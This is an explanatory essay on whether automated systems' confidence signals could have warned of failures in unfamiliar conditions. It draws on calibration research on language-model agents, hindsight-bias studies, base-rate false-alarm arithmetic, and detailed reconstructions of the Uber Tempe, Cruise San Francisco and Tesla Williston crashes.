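# Whether system confidence could have flagged documented failures in novel conditions

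## What counts as a warning the system could have given

Automated systems that steer cars, read aircraft sensors, predict illness or forecast demand often rate the reliability of their own output. The rating may be a probability, a range, a label such as "unknown", or a flag that marks a reading as invalid. Designers use these ratings to decide when a system should stop or hand a decision to someone else, which saves human attention because people step in only when the rating is poor. This protects against errors only if the system's uncertainty rises with its errors, which is not guaranteed in conditions nobody prepared it for.

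Before a failure in unfamiliar conditions, a system may have reported low confidence, reported high confidence even though the conditions were measurably unusual, or given no sign of any kind. For example, in the seconds before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Whether those changes count as a warning depends on how "warning" is defined.

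### Handing over when confidence is low

The question has become pressing for language-model agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes some agents that abstain when their uncertainty is high, others that probe its source, and others that ask the user a clarifying question. These are all forms of *self-triggered escalation*, in which the system stops or asks for help because its own uncertainty passes a threshold. An *external trigger* comes from outside the component that makes the decision, such as a monitor, a second sensor or a person. A *fixed rule*, such as a speed limit or a mandatory second signature, applies regardless of the system's confidence.

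In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) calculate when a system should trigger a warning itself by asking a person instead of acting. Asking has a fixed cost, c_ℓ. Acting costs nothing if the system is right and a larger amount, c_w, if it is wrong. If the system has a probability p of being right, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w, so it should ask whenever p is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%.

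If the system's estimate of p runs 20 points too high, it will keep acting until its true chance of being right drops below 55%. At a true 60% it still acts, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 questions, when asking would have taken only one. The error is entirely in the estimate of p, not in the threshold.

Language models often overestimate their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to hand over decisions. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. An accurate average can also hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80% against a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

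Shaikh's (2026) preprint, *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a similar conclusion theoretically. It treats the hand-over from a small model to a larger one as a stopping problem, and bounds the policy's excess cost by the error in the small model's estimate of its own eventual success. Cases in which the model is "confidently wrong" therefore limit the method. The proofs assume that successive signals are independent given whether the answer will be right, which Shaikh concedes is an idealisation. Even without that assumption, a threshold on uncertainty cannot catch an error when the model signals no uncertainty.

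### Confidence, calibration and novelty

The example of a navigation app is enough to define the remaining terms. Suppose the app predicts that a drive to work will take 25 to 30 minutes and gives that range a 90% chance of being right.

The range and its percentage are the app's *internal confidence*, a term that covers any probability, interval, label or validity flag by which a system grades its own output. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. If the app is well calibrated, about ninety of a hundred such drives should fall inside the range and about ten outside it. One late arrival is therefore no evidence that the app is badly calibrated, nor is one accident in which a system reported 95% confidence evidence that the system is. A single failure can show only what the confidence was on that occasion, because calibration is a property of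 many predictions.

Suppose next that the app's builders used data from mild winters, and one morning it snows heavily. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. Even if the app had a perfect record on dry roads until then, that record gives no assurance that it will work in snow.

The snow is also an example of *detectable novelty*, a departure from the conditions of design or training that someone could have measured at the time from available data. The car's thermometer reads −12°C, and the app's data contains no temperatures below zero. Disagreement between sensors that normally agree also counts, as when the spinning wheels indicate a speed of 40 km/h and the satellite signal indicates 15. The app's own range need not widen in either case. A *novelty detector*, also called an out-of-distribution detector, is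 a separate test that checks whether an input resembles the data used to build the system.

For some systems, the conditions they were designed for are written down. In automated driving, these conditions are called the operational design domain. The NTSB cites a 2016 US federal policy under which the domain should include the speed range, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions for which a vehicle is designed. A written domain makes some kinds of novelty very easy to detect, but it does not help with conditions that nobody thought to list.

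Finally, suppose the weather is mild, the range is narrow, the traffic data look ordinary, and a water main bursts under the road ahead while the car is halfway to work. Internal confidence was normal and no available measurement stood out, so the verdict is *neither*. This is a strong claim about everything that was measurable at the time, and it needs a record good enough to support it. If nobody kept a log of the system's confidence, the right entry is "unknown".

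A range that expresses internal confidence can be wide because of noise or because of inexperience. Whether the lights on the way to work are red or green is a matter of luck, and a thousand more drives would not make them easier to predict. On a first drive through a strange city, almost any arrival time is possible, but a few weeks of driving there would narrow the range a great deal. Statisticians call uncertainty from noise *aleatoric* and uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, connect the growing interest in this distinction with practical uses of machine learning and their safety requirements.

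The border between the two is less firm than their names suggest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that which uncertainty is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. For example, someone with the timetable of the traffic lights would attribute red lights to ignorance, while other drivers would attribute them to luck. Usage also differs between fields. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's fitted parameters, which more training data would reduce, and that physicists use the word "model" in another sense.

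The distinction between noise and inexperience matters for failures in novel conditions because a system may measure noise well and not measure inexperience. If the app computes its range from the spread of past drive times on mild mornings, the range reflects variation from traffic lights and will be just as narrow in the snow. A driver can allow for noise by leaving earlier, but when the app has no experience of the conditions, it is better to ask someone who has driven in snow, which is the purpose of escalation.

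### Four tests for a usable warning

Almost any failure looks avoidable if one is free to say, case by case, what the warning was. It is safer to put the same requirements to every case. A signal counts as a usable warning if:

- it existed, or someone could have computed it, before the harm;
- it stood out from ordinary operation;
- it left enough lead time;
- a plausible response to it would have helped.

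The first requirement limits the evidence to data that the system or its operators had at the time, so a witness statement taken a week later does not qualify, however informative it is.

The second is a comparison with uneventful operation. A confidence score of 0.6 is not a warning if the score stays near 0.6 all day, even though it sounds low. The comparison requires the *false-alarm rate*, the share of uneventful cases in which the same warning would have gone off.

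*Lead time* is the interval between the first usable warning and the last moment at which acting on it would have helped. That last moment usually comes well before the harm. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop. It would otherwise cover that distance in 1.4 seconds, so it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit an obstacle. A warning three seconds before impact therefore leaves a lead time of 1.6 seconds, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and react will use nearly all of it. Lead time can be much longer in other settings, and a forecaster whose model begins to drift may have weeks to act.

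The last requirement is that someone, or the software itself, could have acted on the warning. Braking, refusing to answer, switching to a backup sensor and calling a doctor are all plausible responses if they were available to the people or software involved, but a response that required knowledge nobody had is not. Handing over also helps little if the recipient is no better placed. Shaikh's threshold accounts for the helper's reliability. If the helper is right with probability q, a hand-over carries a penalty γ and an error carries a penalty L, then at the last step the system should escalate only when its own probability of being right is below q − γ/L. With an infallible helper, this is the 75% rule from before. With a helper who is right 80% of the time and the same penalties, the threshold falls to 55%.

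The value of a passed test also depends on whether the system *logged* the signal while it ran or someone *reconstructed* it afterwards from stored data. Reconstruction can show that the information was there, but an analyst who knows the outcome can try many statistics and keep one that changed sharply before the accident. With 100 independent statistics that have no predictive value, the chance that at least one is in its most extreme 1% just before the accident is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A reconstructed signal is therefore stronger evidence if the analyst fixed the method beforehand or also applied it to uneventful periods.

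The other distinction is between signals that someone acted on and signals that went ignored. An ignored alarm still passes the first test. A warning can also go unused without any human inattention, if one software component computes a low confidence score and no other component reads it. Such cases count as failures that confidence could have flagged, but preventing them would have required connecting the confidence measure to the brake, not improving the measure.

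### Hindsight

Even with fixed requirements, whoever applies them knows the outcome. The classic demonstration of how this affects judgment is a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, later reprinted in a medical journal as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of little-known events, including a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were given a false one.

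The extra sentence raised the estimated probability of the reported outcome in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one of the groups, students who correctly read that the British had won put the chance of this at 57.2%, against 33.8% among those who were not told the outcome. A false report that the Gurkhas had won also raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory, from 21.3% to 38.4%.

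Fischhoff also found that knowing the outcome changed which facts looked like signals. Students rated the relevance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.28, those told the British had won rated it 5.78, and those told the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

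Telling people to disregard the outcome also helped little. In a second experiment, students answered as if they did not know what had happened, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of the uninformed group. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the work that followed, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier perspective might reduce it.

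*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a moderate mean effect size of 0.39. Direct replications of Fischhoff's original 1975 study have had mixed results. An online atlas of replications lists three attempts. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. The atlas records the other two as failures, one by Pinto in 2024 and one in *Hindsight Bias* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025).

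The parts of hindsight bias may also move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as 12.6 points *less* foreseeable once they knew the outcome, while their memory of their own earlier expectations shifted 7.2 points towards it. So people who read an accident report won't necessarily find the accident obvious. Their recollections of what they expected are still unreliable, and a log made at the time is much better evidence.

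A related problem affects professional investigators too. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people, 41 of them experts in patient safety or incident investigation, three invented hospital incidents with the findings of an investigation. Only the harm to the patient varied. Participants held the staff more responsible when the patient died than when the patient came to little or no harm (3.25 against 2.99 on a five-point scale), though the effect was weaker among the experts. They rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, almost regardless of the outcome. Readers thus conclude very easily that someone could have seen a failure coming, so the answers to the four tests should rest on times, values and thresholds wherever a record supplies them.

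### Selection and the price of false alarms

The evidence is also distorted because investigators open a file when something has gone wrong. Their reports describe the minutes before a failure in detail but rarely mention how often the same signal appeared on days when nothing happened. Suppose that all ten of ten crash logs show an object's label changing back and forth. This is strong evidence of a usable warning if labels do this once in ten thousand uneventful minutes, but almost no evidence if they do it several times on every trip, and the logs alone cannot show which is true.

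Selection also works in the opposite direction, because accident reports undercount the warnings that worked. When a system reports low confidence, hands over control and so avoids an accident, there is usually nothing to investigate. A low success rate for self-triggered escalation among accidents therefore does not imply a low success rate overall.

The missing figures about uneventful operation matter so much because harm is rare. Imagine a system that makes one harmful decision in every 100,000, and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Most people would call that a good monitor. In ten million decisions there will be 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 90. There will also be 9,999,900 harmless ones, and on 1% of these, 99,999 decisions, the alarm goes off anyway. That makes about 1,100 false alarms for every catch. By Bayes' theorem,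 the probability that a given alarm is genuine is

0.00001 × 0.9 / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0009,

or a little under one in a thousand.

Better detection barely reduces the number of false alarms per catch. Even a monitor that caught every harmful decision would raise 1,000 false alarms for each one. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would reduce that to 111. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

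*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in computer security. It considers a small installation that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which belong to real attacks. If a detector catches 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms are genuine. With a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine even if the detector caught every attack. Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms long before the share of genuine ones fell that low. He based this on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet done the experiment in computer security.

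A monitor with 1,100 false alarms per catch can still be useful, depending on what an alarm sets off. If the response always averts the harm, the monitor is worth using when the harm is more than about 1,100 times as bad as the burden of one response. A second look at a drug dose that might kill a patient could easily meet that condition, but emergency braking on a motorway probably could not, because it can itself cause a crash.

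The ratio of false alarms to catches also depends on the conditions. Suppose that in heavy snow the same system makes one harmful decision in a hundred. Over 10,000 decisions in snow, a monitor that still catches 90% of harmful decisions and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 90 harmful decisions and give 99 false alarms, roughly one for one. Its false alarm rate may be higher in weather for which nobody tuned it. But even a detector that only recognises snow, and so raises an alarm on all 10,000 decisions, would give 99 false alarms per catch, less than a tenth of the number for the much more discriminating monitor in ordinary weather.

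## What driving crash logs show

Automated cars record what their software computes from moment to moment, so after a crash investigators can often establish what the software had detected and when. Driving is therefore a good place to start applying the four tests. Detailed public records exist for three crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. In San Francisco in 2023, a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had nobody on board. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, the driver of a Tesla was using steering and speed assistance but remained responsible for the driving.

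### Changing labels in Tempe

Uber's modified Volvo struck Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and explains how the software handled the objects it detected.

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, or "other" if it was unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that came with the label. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as a new object after each change, according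 to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

The labels and predictions ran as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, the laser sensor) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Changes between static and along the left lane |
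| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right, and a few successive positions would have been enough to show it. But the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her label. When a label did last long enough for a history to build up, the software used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it. A lasting "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could predict a pedestrian's path from observed speed. It never gave her that label because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, a case its design did not cover.

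At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. A feature called action suppression then held back any braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from impact, and the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

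The figures suggest that the car could have stopped if its software had braked when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds and about 52 metres before impact. As in the earlier lead-time example, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 29 metres to stop at the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force. This raises the stopping distance to about 42 metres, which means braking had to start at least 2.1 seconds or so before impact for the car to stop completely.

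The label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, which gives a lead time of 2.1 seconds. Waiting for the change to "bicycle" reduces the lead time to half a second. Software could use either interval, but a person probably couldn't. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. With the same delay, an alert 4.2 seconds before impact would have put her in control with 1.2 seconds left, too late to stop at 7 metres per second squared. The car would have had to slow down by itself to make good use of this warning.

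The car would not have needed to stop completely either. If the software had braked at a mild 3 metres per second squared from 2.6 seconds before impact, within its limit on how fast braking builds up, the car would have reached the same spot about 0.65 seconds later, at about 25 mph. At a normal walking pace, Herzberg would have covered nearly another metre by then. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side, the side she was walking towards, so she might have been almost clear of the car. If it had still hit her, the impact at 25 mph would have been much less violent.

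The changing labels therefore pass three of the tests. The software logged them before the harm, there was enough time for an automatic response, and slowing down was a plausible response. It is unknown whether they stood out from ordinary operation, because the NTSB report on the car's automation gives no figure for how often labels changed on uneventful drives. If they changed often, for example whenever the car passed a bush, braking at every change would have made the car undriveable.

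The evidence on false alarms is indirect. Uber was worried enough about them to build in a one-second delay in emergencies, which suggests that the software saw hazards that weren't there. After the crash Uber removed the delay and told NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and the comparison concerns emergency braking, not label changes. A narrower signal would also have produced fewer false alarms than a count of all label changes. An object on the road ahead that remains unidentified for over a second while the car travels at 45 mph is presumably much rarer than a single label change, and Uber could have used its own logs to measure how rare.

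### Why nothing acted on the doubt

Uber's car could hand over control. It disengaged suddenly after a sensor error or a fault such as a data-recording problem, and with advance notice when it was about to leave the mapped area. On the night of the crash, it reported no sensor or system failure. Doubt about what an object was did not count as a fault, so it did not trigger the handover mechanism, which had worked 19 minutes earlier.

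A check against the written operational design domain would not have helped. Uber allowed testing at night, on urban roads, in dry weather and at up to 45 mph, and all of these conditions held. The list did not mention people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software's design did not account for a crossing like Herzberg's either, but such crossings were not unusual on this road. At the NTSB's request, the city counted pedestrians on a 500-foot stretch around the site, which has no sidewalks, and found 66 in a day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

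Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that were separate from Uber's driving software, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars shared a frequency and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. The operator was another safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In a police re-enactment described by IEEE Spectrum, the driver could see an officer standing with a bicycle from at least 194 metres away, although that driver was moving slowly and knew what to look for.

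Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, which removed the reason that label changes were dangerous, but it did not use those changes as a warning. It also switched Volvo's emergency braking back on and allowed its own system to brake even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. According to Uber, this version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began to brake more than four seconds before impact. Uber was simulating its own product on a crash its engineers had studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar case. It does suggest that the sensors had captured enough data for good software to avoid the crash without measuring its own confidence.

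### A confident prediction in San Francisco

Cruise's software, by contrast, treated unknown objects as possible people. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped for an instant and then dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, wrote the root-cause analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

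Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's software had tracked her for about 35 seconds and labelled her correctly, with no sign of uncertainty. Its predictions about her were mostly right, including that she would be out of the taxi's lane by the time the taxi got there. The taxi accelerated from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), criticises this acceleration in particular. California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and speeding up leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens. Better calibration would not have fixed this, because the prediction came true and the danger came from an event it did not cover.

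That event was the collision in the next lane. Nearly five seconds before the taxi's impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's own, not whether the two might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Within a second, the software could track and label her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment when braking could have avoided contact. The taxi sent its first braking command about half a second later, in response to "occupied space" ahead, and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

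A monitor that responded to the Nissan's collision would have had a lead time of 2.1 seconds, and one that responded to the loss of steady tracking would have had about 1.2 seconds. Whether these signals stood out depends on how one defines them. In city traffic, predicted paths presumably cross all the time, and objects often disappear behind other vehicles. It is much rarer for a pedestrian's track to break up just after a car's path has met hers. There is no published count of how often any of these events occurs in uneventful driving.

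Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the pedestrian either. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. Koopman considers this comparison too lenient, because Exponent also accepts that some drivers who noticed the first collision would have braked or swerved. The software could react in less than two seconds, and the industry often cites fast reactions as a reason to trust automated cars. Slowing down as soon as the Nissan hit the pedestrian would at least have made the second impact less severe.

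### The wrong side of the taxi

The dragging had a different cause. When the taxi's front bumper touched the pedestrian, its collision detector correctly registered a collision. The detector then used tracking data from immediately before the contact to work out which part of the taxi had been hit. By then the taxi's own body hid all of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors except one raised leg, bent outwards towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.

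This mattered because the software chose its response partly by the location of the impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision required the taxi to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane when it stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position. At 1.83 seconds the taxi started moving again and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

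The taxi stopped because its wheels' rotation counts did not match. At 3.8 seconds after impact, the traction control system intervened as the pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's movement. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's count had drifted far enough from the others' to put the taxi into a "degraded state", Cruise's term for a condition in which a malfunction has reduced the car's ability to drive. This brought the taxi to a stop at 8.8 seconds. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. He also objects to Exponent's description of the stop as immediate, because it took three seconds.

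The mismatch is an example of detectable novelty, since the wheel sensors normally agree. Cruise had designed the check to find vehicle faults, and the software did not identify a person as the cause of the wheel slip. The check still worked as an external trigger because it did not rely on the component that had misclassified the collision.

A more sensitive check could have stopped the taxi sooner, perhaps at 3.8 seconds, when traction control intervened. In ordinary driving, such a check would cause many false alarms, since wheels also slip on wet leaves and tram rails. But in the first seconds after a collision, a slipping wheel is far more likely to mean that someone is trapped, so the check could reasonably use a much lower threshold then than on a normal trip. An alarm in heavy snow was more likely to be genuine in the earlier example for the same reason.

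### Doubt about the label, and about the position

The software's label for the pedestrian had come and gone in the seconds before the impact, much as Herzberg's did in Tempe. But Exponent held that this did not contribute to the taxi's behaviour afterwards. The collision software only distinguished motor vehicles and other large objects from everything else, which it treated as vulnerable road users, so a pedestrian and an unidentified object would have received the same response. The software's error came from her position, and even a correct, steady "pedestrian" label would not have changed its decision to pull over.

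The pedestrian's intermittent label could have served as a warning even if it did not cause the software's mistaken finding of a side impact. The software lost her label and her accurate position in the same few seconds because she had been thrown from another car and then disappeared below the sensors' view. A monitor that flagged the loss of tracking would therefore also have flagged a cause of the mistaken finding. Exponent itself lists the inaccurate track as a contributor to that finding.

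The software's confidence that the impact came from the side is unknown. Cruise blacked out nearly all of one section in the analysis's chapter on the collision and one in its chapter on the taxi's response, including the headings. It also removed most of the description of how the collision detector works. The public version does not show whether the detector gave its finding a confidence score, or whether it rated a frontal impact as almost as likely. Koopman used the same redacted documents and assumed that the hidden parts do not contradict the visible ones, but he advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

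The taxi had other evidence before it moved again. Its front wheel ran over the pedestrian and set off the anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after impact, 1.6 seconds before the restart. Hard braking can also set them off, so this alone proves little. The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs while she was under the taxi, but did not label or track them. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) suggests that the software had probably never been trained on images of legs sticking out from under the vehicle.

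Koopman reports that the taxi sent a request for guidance to Cruise's remote staff in Arizona but did not wait for an answer, and started to move about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped. The staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already dragging the pedestrian. According to interview notes from a law firm's investigation for Cruise, one of them could "see and hear bumps". That staff member was better placed than the software, but a request for remote help, which Waymo's cars also make, cannot prevent this sort of harm unless the car stays still until someone can respond.

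Koopman would have the taxi stay where it is after any collision that may have involved a person, until a human confirms that it is safe to move. This fixed rule would have worked even if the software had classified the crash as a side impact with full confidence. It requires only detecting a collision and recognizing that the object might be a person, and Cruise's software had done both. Such collisions are rare, so the rule would cause few unnecessary stops, though each could block a lane while someone checks. Koopman suspects that the prospect of blocked lanes strongly influenced Cruise, which had faced months of complaints about stationary taxis obstructing streets and emergency vehicles.

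### The trailer at Williston

The third crash has become an example in research on uncertainty in machine learning. On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a Florida highway with Autopilot's speed control and lane-keeping switched on. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) suggested that uncertainty estimates might have averted the crash.

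The investigations help show how the software would have had to differ for system confidence to flag the failure. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains why in its *ODI Resume* (2017). The car would brake automatically only if its camera and radar both identified the same threat. The camera's processor identified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rears, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a genuine target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

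An uncertainty score attached to each recognised vehicle would not have helped here, because the software had recognised no vehicle. A score computed for every part of the camera image might have been high where the trailer was, if the method reliably gives high scores to unfamiliar shapes. But the car's existing rule was not to brake when only one of the two sensors detected a threat. NHTSA explains that object classification in such systems is designed to avoid braking for things that are not there. A warning based on uncertainty would have had to override that caution or alert the driver instead.

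An alert within about three seconds of the truck becoming visible could have saved the driver, provided that the camera could pick out the trailer as early as a person could and that he responded. NHTSA's reconstruction indicates that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. At 74 mph, or 33 metres per second, braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 78 metres, so he needed to start braking at least 2.4 seconds or so before impact. That leaves 4.6 seconds for an alert, or about three after allowing 1.5 for him to react.

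Kendall and Gal's claim is possible but unproven. The public findings include no confidence value for the trailer, so there is no way to check whether the software's uncertainty would have been high. It is also unknown how often bridges, overhead signs or parked lorries would have set off the same alert. Experiments that try to predict driving failures from uncertainty can still test the general idea.

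### A limit that was already known

Engineers could discover that the car might miss a crossing truck without measuring its uncertainty. In 2011, a research project sponsored by NHTSA had reported that automatic braking systems could not respond reliably to vehicles crossing ahead. After the crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers whether this had changed, and none said that its systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake in such cases. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

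Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering assistance only on highways and limited-access roads, and with their full attention. Tesla said it was meant for divided highways with clear lane markings. But the system did not restrict use by road type, and the driver had to decide whether a road was suitable. The crash happened at an intersection with no signal, where traffic could turn across the highway.

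The software could have used road type as a warning. It already used the class of road to decide how soon to remind drivers to put their hands on the wheel. A limit based on the same information would have made steering assistance unavailable wherever traffic could cross, long before any truck appeared. Road type gave the earliest warning of any signal in the three crashes, and the response to it would have been simple. But it does not distinguish the dangerous minute from the many safe ones on the same road. An alarm based on it would almost always be false, and a fixed rule would prevent drivers from using the feature on roads where it would usually have worked.

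If the car detected no hands on the wheel, it showed a visual alert, then sounded two chimes over the next 25 seconds, and finally slowed down. These reminders are an external trigger, but they respond to the driver's grip, so a truck turning ahead does not make them come sooner. The driver's last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash.

The two agencies drew different conclusions. NHTSA closed its investigation after finding no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that the system's design had contributed by allowing the driver to disengage for long periods and to use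 the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. NHTSA had assessed whether the car met its specification, while the NTSB also assessed whether the specification was adequate. The NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers of similar systems limit where drivers can use them.

NHTSA included crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds of a change out of it. If it had counted only crashes with Autopilot still active at impact, it would have missed those in which the system returned control to the driver one second earlier, and the system would have looked more successful than it was. Such a hand-over is a warning before the crash, but at highway speed it leaves the driver no time to react.

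Hard limits on the types of road where these systems could operate remained an issue after the Williston crash. The NTSB again listed risk assessment of the operational design domain among the safety issues in its investigation of another fatal Tesla crash. And the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how, on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla using partial automation drove under the side of a semitrailer moving at about 11 mph. The collision sheared off the car's roof, as at Williston, almost three years after that first crash had shown that these systems could not be relied on to detect the side of a trailer.

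## What aviation accident reports show about sensors and cross-checks

The Tesla at Williston could brake automatically only when its camera and radar identified the same threat. Aircraft designers rely much more on agreement between sensors, because aircraft automation seldom computes a probability that a reading is correct. Its internal confidence is usually a *validity flag*, a code that a sensor unit attaches to the values it sends. On the Airbus A330, for example, the code can mean "normal operation", "failure warning" or "no computed data", and the flight control computers ignore any value flagged as invalid.

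A validity flag covers only the faults that the unit can detect in itself. A badly fitted sensor can produce a normal electrical signal with the wrong value. Designers therefore install two or three of each important sensor and have software compare them. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which. With three, the software can *vote*, for example by using the middle value. If the sensors read 3°, 4° and 50°, the software uses 4° and the faulty reading has no effect. Voting fails if the same cause corrupts two sensors in the same way, which engineers call a *common-mode failure*.

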